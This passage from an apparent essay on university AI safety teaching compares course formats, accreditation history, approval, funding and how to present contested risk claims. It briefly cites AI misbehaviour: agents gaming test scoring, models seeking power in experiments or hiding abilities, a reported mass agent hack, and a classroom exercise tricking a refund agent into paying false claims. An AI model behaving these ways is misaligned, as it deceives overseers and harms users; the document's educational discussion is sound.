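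An elective is the better choice if preparing a few people well matters more than teaching everyone a little. This is plausible for research, where 39 hours is enough to attempt a project. It is much less plausible for engineering practice, because the person who later gives a refund agent an unlimited budget may well be one of the 165 students who chose another course.

Supporters of embedded modules can argue that the host course has already taught the background. For example, Li's notes on reward models point out that an attacker could poison the human feedback, which draws on week 4, or extract the reward model, which draws on week 5. A separate course would have to teach both attacks from the beginning.

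But the argument also depends on a short unit being long enough. Li allows 30 minutes for the problems of alignment and the main remedies, including a ten-minute exercise. That leaves 20 minutes for three kinds of failure and three remedies, or just over three minutes each. One slide states as a theorem that an AI that knows the truth "should win" where debate can establish the truth. Whether it wins depends on the judge, and a class with another half hour could look for a debate that the wrong side wins.

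A compulsory course can reach every student in a programme and teach the subject in depth, if the department can staff it every year and students who did not choose it still learn from it. Evidence from electives cannot settle whether they would, because those students chose to take them. A course like Chicago's also needs one person who can teach security, safety and governance, or several people who will plan it together.

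At the University of York, training lead Colin Paterson designs modules that let students from different disciplines "speak the same language", as he explains in the university's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*. A law professor leads the legal training, and a sociologist coordinates the training in responsible AI. Few departments could assemble such a team for one elective.

The forms also differ in how likely they are to survive when the person who pushed for them leaves. An elective is likely to stop unless a colleague wants to teach it. An embedded module can disappear without anyone outside the class noticing, because the next instructor only has to use week 15 for something else. A compulsory course is safer because the department has to find another teacher or change the degree, though the new teacher may not want to teach it.

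York's centre would probably survive the loss of one person, but it depends on a grant from UKRI, Britain's public research funder. The university currently advertises a stipend of £20,780 a year, so stipends for 60 students would total about £5 million over four years, before fees and staff costs.

### How process safety became compulsory

Chemical engineering schools have faced the same choice over process safety, which is about preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants. Industry took the subject much more seriously after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, and between 1989 and 1992 lecturers got workshops, free homework problems, a textbook and a programme called SAChE, which went on to produce 70 teaching modules. *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 21% of departments in a 2006 survey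 had a compulsory course in process safety.

On 19 December 2007, an explosion at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, killed four employees and injured 32 people, 28 of them at nearby businesses. The company made a petrol additive. Its cooling and relief systems could not control a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction and the faster reaction produces more heat. (If a reaction doubles its speed with every 10 °C, a rise of 30 °C makes it release heat eight times as fast.)

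The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found a gap in the engineers' education. The designers of the process had not recognised all its hazards, although one had a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering (CSB, 2012). *CSB Recommendations From the T2 Laboratories Inc. Investigation* adds that most American bachelor's programmes did not specifically teach students to recognise or manage reactive hazards.

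In 2009 the board asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) to work with ABET, the body that accredits engineering degrees, on adding this topic. AIChE went further and proposed wording that covered all process hazards. ABET approved the wording in October 2011, and it took effect in autumn 2012, according to *Student Handbook for Process Safety*.

ABET's current *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) requires chemical engineering curricula to apply science to the design, analysis and control of processes, "including the hazards associated with these processes". ABET does not prescribe specific courses, so a department can meet this requirement with a separate course or with units in existing ones. The requirement has lasted about 15 years without depending on any single lecturer, and no elective is guaranteed to do the same. The clause also appears in the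 revision proposed for 2027–28.

### What departments did with the requirement

The share of departments with a compulsory process safety course rose from 21% in 2006 to 27% in 2012, 37% in 2014 and nearly half in 2023. The fastest rise came just after the accreditation requirement took effect, which suggests that the requirement helped. But different researchers ran these surveys, and only 106 departments answered in 2012 and 81 in 2014, so chance could explain the ten-point rise between those years. *Modernizing Satisfaction of the ABET/Aiche Process Safety Criterion through an across-the-Curriculum Approach* (2022) cites a 2015 survey that found dedicated classes in only 23% of programmes.

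The increase since 2006 is too large to dismiss as chance. The 2023 figure is probably somewhat too high, though, because committee members emailed colleagues they knew to ask for replies, and 54% of the respondents taught process safety themselves.

Even with the requirement, the most common choice in 2023 was to rely on existing courses:

| Where departments taught process safety | Share of departments | Share of graduating students in the survey | Median graduating class |
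|---|---|---|---|
| Existing courses only | 46% | 41% | 49 |
| A compulsory course only | 22% | 26% | 63 |
| Both | 22% | 33% | 73 |

Larger departments may find it easier to staff a separate course, but the link with size is weak. Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant, and it barely met the threshold.

Coverage also varied within degrees. In earlier surveys of individual courses, 97% of final-year design courses included process safety, compared with 12% of introductory first-year courses. About two-thirds of reaction engineering, process control and laboratory courses covered it.

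Ford and colleagues asked what level departments expected students to reach in 19 skills, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. Departments that taught these skills only within existing courses expected fewer of them, and at a lower level, than departments with a compulsory course. This surprised Ford and colleagues, because a department could set the same goals either way.

Embedding may lead to shallow teaching, but the survey does not establish this, because it recorded what staff expected and did not test any students. The groups also differed in how many respondents taught process safety themselves. In departments with only a compulsory course, 19 of the 21 respondents did, as did 17 of the 21 in departments with both, compared with 12 of the 44 in departments that used only existing courses. Someone who runs a course knows its goals in detail and may describe them generously,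 while a colleague who teaches plant design may not know what is taught in the reactor class.

Two universities tried to solve this coordination problem. Carter, in *Integrating Process Safety across the Curriculum*, describes how Northeastern University built eight learning outcomes, agreed on by lecturers and industry, into eight core courses. Davis, Xie and colleagues, in *Integrating Chemical Process Safety into a Chemical Engineering Curriculum*, chose integration at Minnesota Duluth because a new course would have meant deciding what to cut. They also drew up eight outcomes, and they report every year for accreditation and to a board of industry advisers. With a written list and a yearly report, a department can notice when a unit has disappeared.

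Neither form solved the problem of who should teach. Six respondents with a compulsory course said it was hard to staff, and one wrote that "most faculty are not eager to teach such a course". Daniel Crowl, who co-wrote the standard textbook, says these complaints have not changed since 1990.

Free materials have not been enough either. By 2022, SAChE had 36 online courses, but 37% of departments required none of them. An AI department should therefore not assume that lecturers will teach safety just because they have good materials.

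A separate course was also hard to schedule. One respondent said that students need the core engineering courses first, but should learn process safety before they start their final design project. A nine-month master's in AI would have the same problem, with less time to fit the courses in. Students need some machine learning before a safety course makes sense, and they need the safety course before they choose a project.

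### Embedded ethics in computer science

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which began in 2017, places philosophers in computer science courses to teach short ethics units connected to the technical material. A machine learning class, for example, might discuss which errors in a lending model are unfair. Neither the philosopher nor the computer scientist has to teach outside their own field.

An AI safety specialist could work in the same way, teaching a unit in each of four courses a year instead of running one course. The four instructors would not need to learn the field, but all four units would depend on the same person or budget. The units would also take more preparation than one lecture given four times, because each has to fit the course it belongs to. Reports on embedded ethics have relied largely on student surveys, which are weak evidence of learning.

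### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference for graduate teaching is that chemical engineering undergraduates mostly take the same core courses. Graduate students choose many of theirs. A department might adapt Northeastern's approach like this:

| Host course | Three-hour unit | Task for students |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward misspecification | Find the number of attempts at which true success peaks |
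| Language models | Evaluation | Test a refunds chatbot and calculate the uncertainty in its error rate |
| Security | Attacks on agents | Try to make the refund agent pay a false claim |
| Statistics | Comparing models | Decide whether a four-point lead on a benchmark is real |

A student who took all four host courses would get 12 hours of safety teaching, nearly a third of a separate course. But if each student chose eight courses out of 20 at random, only 1.4% would take all four host courses, and 10% would take none. Real choices are not random, and a student who avoids machine learning would be even more likely to miss the safety teaching entirely. At graduate level, embedding safety in existing courses reaches everyone only if the host course is compulsory, like tae's introduction or a final project.

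Process safety also has more settled methods than AI safety. Of the 38 compulsory courses in the 2023 survey that used a textbook, 89% used the same one. AI safety instructors still disagree about whether bias belongs in the subject, so two departments could meet a similar requirement with courses that have almost nothing in common. A broad requirement would allow this, while a detailed one could commit departments to methods that stop working within a year.

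The chemical industry had permits, regulators and a federal board that could trace an accident to something an engineer had never learned. An AI system's failure is rarely so easy to trace to one missing topic. If an agent pays false claims, the cause could be the model's training, the payment software or a manager who removed a limit on the agent, and each is covered in a different course.

The surveys and the board's recommendation concerned bachelor's degrees. ABET's subject requirements also apply to master's degrees that seek accreditation, but its engineering criteria do not cover doctorates. ABET's requirements for software engineering include security and testing but have no clause on hazards. It could therefore be a long time before accreditation requires graduate departments to teach AI safety.

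A department with one specialist could run an elective and have that person also teach a session in a compulsory introductory course. The elective would give some students enough time for real work, and the session would reach students who don't take the elective. The department should have at least two people who can teach the full course before making it compulsory, and one of them should already have taught it without the other.

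## What stands in the way of a new course

A specialist who wants to teach a department's first AI safety elective needs a course number, a place in the timetable, teaching assistants, and colleagues who will not object. Most of these are just as hard to get for any new AI course. Two difficulties are worse for AI safety: few academics can teach it, and some doubt that the field is ready to be taught.

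Nobody seems to have surveyed people who tried to start AI safety courses, so the closest evidence comes from engineering ethics. *Faculty Perceptions of Challenges to Educating Engineering and Computing Students About Ethics* (Polmear, Bielefeldt and colleagues, 2019) analysed 31 interviews with people who taught ethics and the social effects of technology.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who mentioned it |
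|---|---|
| Colleagues' lack of interest or support | 48% |
| Students' lack of interest | 42% |
| Accreditation, often as a box to tick | 39% |
| Colleagues' lack of training or experience | 32% |
| Full curriculum | 29% |
| Lack of support or career reward from the university | 29% |
| Belief that the subject is not engineering | 26% |

These figures cannot show how often each obstacle stops a course. The researchers chose people whose ethics teaching looked impressive, so they probably missed most of those who had tried and given up. Exactly as many interviewees (48%) described support from colleagues as described a lack of it. Two of the researchers also coded a sample of the passages separately, and on colleagues' interest and full curricula they agreed only moderately. (Their kappa was 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.)

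Two recent publications on AI in engineering education deal mainly with AI as a tool. Njeck and Coley (2026), in *Engineering Faculty at the Frontline of AI Workforce Readiness*, interviewed five engineering academics at one American university that encourages the use of AI. The academics worried that students rely on AI too much, and that it raises problems of privacy, cheating and environmental damage. Someone with those worries might well welcome a course that teaches students to test models.

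The other publication, *Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Education* (2026), is a white paper from CAETS, the international council of engineering academies. Its safety section is about protecting students' data and stopping AI tools from giving dangerous advice, for example in a chemistry lab. But CAETS also wants engineers to verify AI output and know when to override it, and a professor proposing a safety course could quote that.

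### Getting approval

A permanent course usually needs approval from several committees, which check whether it overlaps with other courses and whether there are resources to keep teaching it. The rules differ between universities, so the dates and probabilities in this example are invented.

A professor submits a proposal in September 2027. Four committees, from the department up to the graduate school, have to approve it one after another, and each meets once a month. The catalogue for autumn 2028 closes at the end of January, so the professor has five meetings in which to get four approvals. If a committee approves a proposal 70% of the time and otherwise asks for changes, the chance of meeting the deadline is

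$$5 \times 0.7^4 \times 0.3 + 0.7^5 = 0.53$$

If the professor misses the catalogue deadline, the first class moves to autumn 2029. The wait is long because the committees work in sequence and the catalogue closes only once a year, not because any committee is slow. The professor can improve the odds by showing a draft to all four committees over the summer. If that raises the approval rate to 90%, the chance of meeting the deadline rises to 92%.

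A special-topics course already has a number in the catalogue, so often only the department has to agree to the new title. The same professor could ask in October 2027 and teach the course in January 2028 and again in January 2029, before a permanent course that missed the deadline would have started.

Princeton's safety seminars very probably began under existing special-topics numbers. *Formal methods with-and-for machine learning* (Gupta, 2026) has the number COS 598B and the general title "Advanced Topics in Computer Science". Peter Henderson's safety seminar was COS 598A the year before, and Elad Hazan's earlier one was COS 597Q. Hazan's *Teaching* page also lists a course on control theory as COS 597D, so Princeton seems to reuse 597 and 598 for different subjects.

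Carnegie Mellon has done the same openly. Liu's *16-883 Special Topics* describes a course on provably safe robots, but one student in it wrote a survey of jailbreak attacks on AI models. Carnegie Mellon's seminar on embodied AI safety may have taken a different route, as may the Harvard course, which Barak describes only as "graduate level".

A special-topics course may not count towards a required part of the degree, some universities limit how often a topic can run under a temporary number, and the department has no duty to offer the course again. It makes sense to teach the course once or twice under a temporary number, then apply for a permanent one with enrolment figures and student work as evidence. The University of Massachusetts Amherst appears to have done something similar when CS 690F became COMPSCI 684.

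The permanent description should also leave room for change. CAETS points out that universities usually revise curricula on cycles of several years, which is too slow for a description that names models or benchmarks. A description such as "how training rewards go wrong, how to test models, and how people can oversee them" lets the instructor replace every reading without going back to a committee.

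### Room in a full curriculum

One person Polmear and colleagues interviewed worked at a university where the state had limited degrees to 120 credits. Most of the university's engineering majors required 132 or 136. The staff were looking for three or four compulsory classes to cut and did not intend to add one on ethics.

Graduate degrees have fewer compulsory courses, but a new requirement still takes students from other courses. Suppose a department has 200 graduate students who each choose five electives from a list of 40, for an average of 25 students per elective. A new safety elective with 35 students would take, on average, less than one student from each of the others, so hardly anyone would notice.

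If the department instead makes the safety course compulsory and cuts the number of electives to four, the other courses lose 200 enrolments between them. The average class falls from 25 students to 20, and a class of 12 may fall to nine or ten. If the minimum is ten, that class may not run, and its instructor may well have a vote on the change. This would explain why a department can welcome a safety course as an elective but oppose making the same course compulsory.

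CAETS suggests freeing hours by spending less time on long hand calculations, routine programming, step-by-step training in one software package, exercises with a single right answer, and facts that are easy to look up. An instructor could replace a set of routine coding exercises with one on checking AI-written code. But most of these savings are in undergraduate courses, and they come in small pieces that might make room for a two-hour unit in an existing course, but not for a new one. Since CAETS is arguing for AI in general, colleagues could also cite the same list to make room for lessons on using AI design tools.

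Departments sometimes also cite a full curriculum as a polite way to say no. Fewer of the ethics teachers mentioned a full curriculum than mentioned colleagues' lack of interest. That comparison is only suggestive because of how the researchers chose the sample and coded the passages, but departments do find room for subjects they consider essential. A professor who is told that the timetable is full could ask which course the department would drop for a subject it really wanted, and if nobody can name one, the problem is space.

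### What accreditation requires

Accreditation can make a degree hard to change, because staff worry that a new course will displace material that an outside panel expects. Njeck and Coley link accreditation to rigid curricula in their review of earlier research, but they do not include accreditation among the reservations they report from their interviews.

Accreditation is not a barrier for most American graduate courses. Departments mainly seek it for bachelor's degrees, few master's programmes apply, and ABET's engineering criteria do not cover doctorates. A professor who hears that a graduate elective would endanger accreditation can check whether the degree is accredited. Graduate degrees are more often accredited in Britain and some other countries, particularly master's degrees that include the undergraduate years.

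ABET does not require engineering students to learn about AI safety either. Its seven general outcomes for 2025–26, as Njeck and Coley summarise them, are solving engineering problems, design, communication, ethical and professional responsibility, teamwork, experiments, and acquiring new knowledge. None mentions AI, but several would fit a safety course well. A replication assignment can provide evidence that students meet the outcome on experiments, and a hazard analysis can do the same for design and professional responsibility. In an accredited degree, the professor can therefore present the course as a way to meet existing requirements.

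That argument can backfire. Some ethics teachers in Polmear and colleagues' study said accreditation had reduced their subject to a formality. At one university the staff were "nominally ticking that box" by teaching little more than safety culture and intellectual integrity. Another interviewee said academics resent ABET for interfering with their freedom, which makes it hard to get them to teach ethics just because ABET requires it.

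Engineering New Zealand, the country's professional body for engineers, has begun to ask about AI directly. Engineering New Zealand's *Topical Accreditation Issue 2025/2026* is a one-page request to universities and other providers due for accreditation in that period. They have to include a brief report on six matters:

- how students gain a general understanding of AI, so that they can choose suitable tools
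- how students learn about its strengths and weaknesses, such as hallucination and bias
- what each engineering discipline needs, including specialist skills for building AI tools
- how staff deal with ethical and responsible use, including bias and intellectual property
- how the provider protects academic integrity when it assesses basic engineering concepts
- whether staff have found new ways to teach with generative AI.

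This is a request for information and sets no standard that a degree must meet. A safety course would give a department substantial material for the second and fourth headings. However, the department could answer both with one lecture on hallucination and a policy on chatbots, so the request creates only a weak incentive to develop a whole course. CAETS expects accreditors to update their criteria for AI, but it discusses using AI tools ethically and effectively, which is again a different subject from how AI systems fail.

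### Finding someone to teach it

Many lecturers can explain gradient descent or lead a discussion about responsibility, but far fewer can also judge whether a student's experiment on a language model supports the student's conclusion. Ethics teachers interviewed by Polmear and colleagues described a similar gap. One electrical engineering professor said it takes "a very rare individual" to know enough about both the technical content and its social side. Another interviewee, at a research university, said that most of the engineering staff there had never worked in industry, so they could not draw on experience of the problems most of their students would meet at work.

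Workshops are the usual way to raise AI literacy among staff. CAETS recommends them, giving "Using generative AI to create course materials" as an example, and adds that the aim is not to turn every professor into an AI specialist. That is sensible for most teaching, but a safety course needs at least one teacher who is close to a specialist.

A department with no such person can help someone become one, and outside funders have paid for this. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists a grant of $94,600 to Johns Hopkins University for course buyouts, which pay for part of a professor's teaching time so that someone else can teach the class. The money was to let Anqi Liu explore and prepare for AI safety work, and to pay for a retreat with her doctoral students. Liu did not have to create a course in return. At first, a buyout means the professor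 teaches less, which is awkward if nobody else can take over the class.

Open Philanthropy also recommended $500,000 over four years for two of Hazan's graduate students at Princeton, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen, to develop courses, teach and do research. Both were considering a move from optimisation algorithms to alignment. According to the university, they were teaching assistants on Hazan's seminar in autumn 2023. If they split the money equally, each would receive $62,500 a year.

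The drawback is that graduate students leave. Princeton already had another professor, Henderson, who could teach the subject in 2025, but a small department might spend the same money and lose its only teachers when they graduate. Guest lecturers from companies and other universities cost less, but those who leave after their lecture will not be there to help when an experiment fails later in the course.

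### Research and promotion

At research universities, promotion depends mostly on publications and grants. A new course takes time away from both, and in a fast-moving field it continues to do so because the instructor has to replace readings and exercises every year.

One civil engineer interviewed by Polmear and colleagues advised a student group that designed projects for poor communities, and thought this was the only part of teaching ethics he did well. His university gave him "a pat on the back". He expected senior colleagues to call a month of such work "career suicide" for someone without a permanent post. Another interviewee worried about poor student ratings, although she thought academics mostly fear consequences that never happen.

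Professors probably have better incentives to teach AI safety at graduate level than to teach undergraduate ethics, because the course can support their own research. A seminar attracts students who may want to write a thesis in the field, and projects sometimes turn into papers. External money is also available. Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment* describes a $31,773 grant to Daniel Brown to develop an alignment course, and a recommended $140,000 from the same funder for his research on verifying AI systems. The two grants complement each other for someone who already works on alignment, though the research grant is more than four times as large. A specialist in bridges or power grids who agrees to teach the course because nobody else will gets much less out of it.

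A department could encourage staff to develop a new course by counting it as one and a half courses in their teaching load for the first year, and by accepting published teaching materials as evidence for promotion. Colleagues would have to cover the other half course, so the department will probably be willing to make this allowance for only one new course at a time.

Low student ratings are mostly a problem for compulsory courses, and making the work more realistic can help. One interviewee changed a compulsory course on ethical issues in software so that teams spent the term advising a real client. Before the change, some students had been interested only in the hackers. Afterwards, he said, students no longer questioned whether software design raised ethical issues. An AI safety class could test a chatbot that its own university runs, if the staff responsible for it agree and want to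 know the results.

### Computing and assistants

A graduate safety course needs much less than the new computing facilities, cloud services and licences that CAETS warns universities may need for AI. Harvard offered $500 for each of about 23 final projects, or at most $11,500 in total.

Experiments with long-running agents could be expensive. In a test by Kirgis and colleagues, each agent that tried to write a research paper had a budget of $3,000 for the language model alone. Giving 23 groups the same budget would cost $69,000. An instructor should set a hard spending limit on every account, because an agent stuck in a loop will keep running up charges overnight.

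In red-teaming exercises, students may send a model many harmful requests, and the company that runs it may suspend their accounts. The instructor can ask the company for permission in advance or use open models on rented machines. Open models also stay available in the same version, so students can exactly repeat an experiment from an earlier year.

Teaching assistants are harder to find than computing time. Departments often allocate them by enrolment, so a seminar with 20 students may get none, and the few people who can help with experiments usually have their own theses to write. Harvard had four assistants for about 70 students. Course design can reduce the work considerably. In Princeton University's COS 598A, which had two assistants, students ran the debates themselves, with up to five on each panel and two panels a week. They also wrote at least four short responses to the readings,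 which the staff graded for effort and thoughtfulness, not correctness.

If 50 students write four responses each and an assistant spends three minutes on each response, marking takes ten hours over the term. With detailed comments, at 15 minutes per response, it would take 50 hours. Quick marking gives students little guidance, and feedback was already the weakest item in Harvard's evaluation. The debates also limit the class to 50 students, because two panels of five each week for ten weeks give 100 places and each student needs two.

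### Course-development grants

For several years, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered academics grants for new courses on AI alignment and other subjects it wanted more people to study. It has closed the programme "for the foreseeable future", but the grant terms are still a useful guide to what a first course costs.

A mid-career academic could expect roughly $30,000 to $50,000 from the funder to cover summer salary, buyouts, graduate assistants and up to $10,000 for guest speakers. Applicants sent a one-page outline, a short reading list, a budget and a CV, which is much less paperwork than many research grants require. After the course, recipients had to submit the syllabus, enrolment figures, student evaluations and half a page on how the teaching had gone. The funder hoped they would teach the course at least three times but did not require this.

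Brown's August 2023 grant of $31,773 was close to the lower end of the range, and comes to $10,591 per round over three rounds of teaching. *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* describes a mixture of lectures, research readings and a project, on topics such as learning people's preferences and reinforcement learning with a person in the loop. Open Philanthropy also recommended $58,141 for Ben Levinstein at the University of Illinois to develop "Computation and Humanity's Future", a course that covers alignment among other topics in computer science and philosophy.

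The programme was never mainly about AI safety. Only about five of the 17 entries in Coefficient Giving's list of past grantees are clearly on AI. Many of the others cover effective altruism or longtermism, the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in people's decisions. Most of the listed courses would therefore have been little help to an engineering department.

Universities also had a reason to dislike the terms, because the funder paid no more than 10% of direct costs for overheads such as buildings and administration. On a grant with $40,000 of direct costs, a university that normally charges 50% would have received at most $4,000 instead of $20,000, so its research office might not have been eager to help.

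Some funding is still available. A Coefficient Giving grant-maker has invited academics and graduate students at research universities to get in touch if they want to run a version of the Harvard seminar, and said the organisation may be able to help with administrative costs. This offer is much vaguer than a buyout. Coefficient Giving also has a broad call for programmes and events. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a University of Washington funding notice, lists courses and seminars among the activities the call may fund.

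Applying for a grant can require further internal approval. For a related funding call on risks from advanced AI, UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) asks staff to notify the university's foundation office and submit an intake form before the university's own deadlines. A professor should check these deadlines along with those for course approval, because a grant that arrives after the department has fixed next year's teaching cannot pay for anyone's time that year.

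Universities have their own funding for AI courses in general. University of Maryland's *AIM Course Development Grants* offered up to $50,000 in 2026 for an introductory AI course, but the course had to suit a broad undergraduate audience and involve a team of three staff, so a graduate safety seminar would not have qualified for that track. Stanford University offers seed grants for changes to courses, including graduate courses, that "meaningfully address or integrate AI". A unit on testing models should qualify.

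All of this money helps most in the first year. A department may drop the course when the grant ends, so the professor should ask beforehand who will pay for assistants in the third year. Outside money can also raise questions about who shapes the content, and the department should settle these before accepting it.

### Is the subject settled enough?

Some engineers regard the effects of technology as outside their field. One of the ethics teachers told Polmear and colleagues that the only person in a department who teaches such material gets "labeled not a real engineer". A professor teaching AI safety can answer this objection more easily than an ethics teacher can, by showing sceptical colleagues material that is clearly engineering, such as a proof about reward functions or the table in which a coding agent's test score keeps rising as its true success falls.

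A better-informed colleague may object that the field has no agreed methods. The instructor of the winter 2024 alignment course partly concedes this in *About This Course*, calling alignment "a nascent field" whose research norms and strategies are "just being figured out". He adds that judging the risks of systems that do not exist yet is very different from the problems computer scientists usually face. A committee could reasonably conclude that such a subject should not be compulsory.

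It would be strange to reject an AI safety elective for lack of a standard textbook, because graduate seminars exist largely to study unsettled research. Gupta's seminar at Princeton covers combining generative AI with formal methods, which is also new and changing fast, and its students read recent research papers. A department that accepts a course like that needs a better argument against one on AI safety.

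The format can also make disagreement part of the training. In the debates at Princeton University, one student presents a paper, two defend it and two criticise it, like reviewers for a conference. Critics have to say which experiment is missing rather than just call the experiments unconvincing. The rest of the class scores the paper from 1 to 10 before and after the debate, then sees how the scores have changed. A change shows that someone was persuasive, but not necessarily right, so the instructor still has to point out when the class has been persuaded of something wrong.

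A proposal will also be easier to approve if it separates the skills students will learn from the claims they will examine. Even if one committee member puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten and another at one in a million, they can still agree that a graduate engineer should know how little a model's perfect score on 30 test questions proves.

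## Contested claims and conflicts of interest in the classroom

A lecturer can teach those skills without taking sides, but students will still ask how worried they should be, and experts disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, with Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance is effectively zero. The survey also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. People who already worry may be more likely to study the subject, so this finding doesn't show that learning about it makes people worry.

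### The argument of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

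Others disagree with the estimate or with the whole exercise. The optimists described in the Los Angeles Times point out that people dealt with earlier threats, such as the Y2K bug, as they emerged, and argue that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous testing. Her example is the use of AI in nuclear operations, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, which cites an article in WIRED.

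A class can learn a lot from the press coverage alone. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article gives Hubinger's estimate as a risk "this decade", but the article itself gives it as "within the next decade", a period more than twice as long. The article also leaves out his remark that "the risk from present models is low", which Common Dreams includes in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Someone who read only the summary could easily think he was talking about today's chatbots.

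### Labelling one lecture

Students can follow such a dispute more easily if the lecturer labels each claim on the slides. An established finding is something that people have observed under stated conditions and that others can check. A contested inference extends findings to systems or situations that nobody has tested, and some competent people accept the findings but reject the extension. A forecast gives the probability of an event by some date. A lecture on catastrophic risk might use the labels like this:

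| Claim | Label | What to tell students |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models sometimes exploit a test's scoring instead of doing the task | Finding | METR saw this repeatedly, but the rate can depend on the instructions |
| In summer 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked another company | Finding | The event happened, but explaining why takes inference |
| Models that seek power in experiments will do so in ordinary use | Contested inference | Experiments show what a model can do, and may differ from real use |
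| AI that helps build its successors will soon improve explosively | Contested inference | *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement is real but argues that it will not lead to a fast takeoff |
| AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years | Forecast | Hinton finds the figure reasonable but says nobody knows how to estimate it |

A claim's label can change over time. Before July 2026, a lecturer would have had to call the second claim a forecast. A recommendation, such as slowing AI development, needs a separate label because two people with the same forecast may disagree about how much benefit to give up for safety.

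Survey results are easy to mislabel because they are findings about researchers' opinions but only forecasts about AI. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). Even if Cybernews had picked the researchers at random, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. A much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers, led to headlines about a 5% chance of extinction, but critics thought it might be biased towards alarm, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported.

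Many of the contested inferences appear in blog posts, which students may not know how to judge. The instructor of the winter 2024 alignment course says in *About This Course* that he uses conference-style papers where possible and otherwise gives students tips for interpreting the broader literature.

### Finding the source of a disagreement

A class can split a forecast into steps to see where two people differ. The numbers here are invented:

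| Step | Worried expert | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI far more capable than people within ten years | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| If so, it pursues goals that conflict with human survival | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| If so, people fail to stop it | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| All three | 10% | 0.12% |

The totals differ by a factor of more than 80, but nearly all of the difference comes from the last step, so the class should spend its time on whether people could stop such a system. The optimists' argument about the physical world concerns the same question. But splitting a forecast into steps can mislead, because every extra step lowers the total unless its probability is 1, and the list leaves out any route to disaster that nobody thought of.

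Waiting ten years will not settle the matter either. If a student starts out thinking the two experts are equally likely to be right, humanity's survival over that period should raise the optimist's chance of being right only from 50% to about 53%, because even the worried expert gave survival a 90% probability. Instructors could instead ask what each expert predicts for the next twelve months, such as whether testers will catch a model hiding its abilities without being told to.

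### Students who give up, and students who shrug

One instructor, while preparing to teach an AI safety course for the fourth time, in autumn 2024, listed problems that could arise. Most of them had not occurred in the instructor's own classes.

| What students may conclude | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Alignment is too hard and time is too short, so disaster is inevitable | Emphasise work on alignment and governance, show students how they could contribute, and discuss a pause in AI development |
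| The threat appears from nowhere and makes no sense | Explain the foundations of AI and how the field arrived at language models |
| New technology is exciting, so there is little to worry about | Explain the conceptual problems in terms familiar from industry, with many examples |
| AI ethics matters more than alignment | Present ethical harms as misalignment that is already happening |
| This was just another course | Connect it to students' own subjects, and suggest further courses, careers or activism |

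The first remedy works only if the instructor is honest about what the research has achieved. Students who hear that a method is promising and later find out that it fails on capable models may be more discouraged than before. The third row also needs care, because a student who has studied the evidence and still isn't worried hasn't failed the course. An instructor who uses the fourth remedy is taking a side in the dispute about what AI safety includes, and should say so.

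The comments in Harvard's evaluation contain no sign of despair. One student had learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI", another called safety the world's most important problem, and a third still thought of AI as a normal technology. These students had competed for a place and may have been unusually resilient. Still, 18 of the 32 respondents said the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much".

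Some students will need to talk about this outside class. Barak found that students often used his office hours to discuss the future of AI rather than to ask the usual questions about homework. An instructor could set aside time for these conversations and find out beforehand where the university offers careers advice and counselling.

### Barak and OpenAI

A conflict of interest exists when a person's job, income or loyalties could influence a judgement they owe to someone else, even if the judgement is unaffected. Barak taught the Harvard course while working on OpenAI's alignment team. He wrote during the term that the potential conflict was obvious and that he was not yet sure how well he was handling it. He found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and knew the company's methods better than other methods, which is how a timetable can favour a company without anyone intending it.

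Harvard's course page told students about Barak's job at OpenAI and encouraged them to use models from several companies. He added that he would be glad to see graduates work for OpenAI's competitors. Students with concerns could contact him, his staff or the school's administration. A named person outside the course would be a better first contact, since students may not want to complain to the people who grade them.

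OpenAI has said that it wants to develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. One commenter on a later account of the course still worried that such courses would brush aside this plan, which the commenter considers extremely dangerous, and discuss short-term harms instead. Another commenter replied that a link to OpenAI need not be a problem, as long as the instructor makes clear that many reasonable people find what AI companies do highly irresponsible. Disclosing the job would not meet this condition, because students would also need to hear why people object to it. Barak's own remedy was to invite a variety of speakers.

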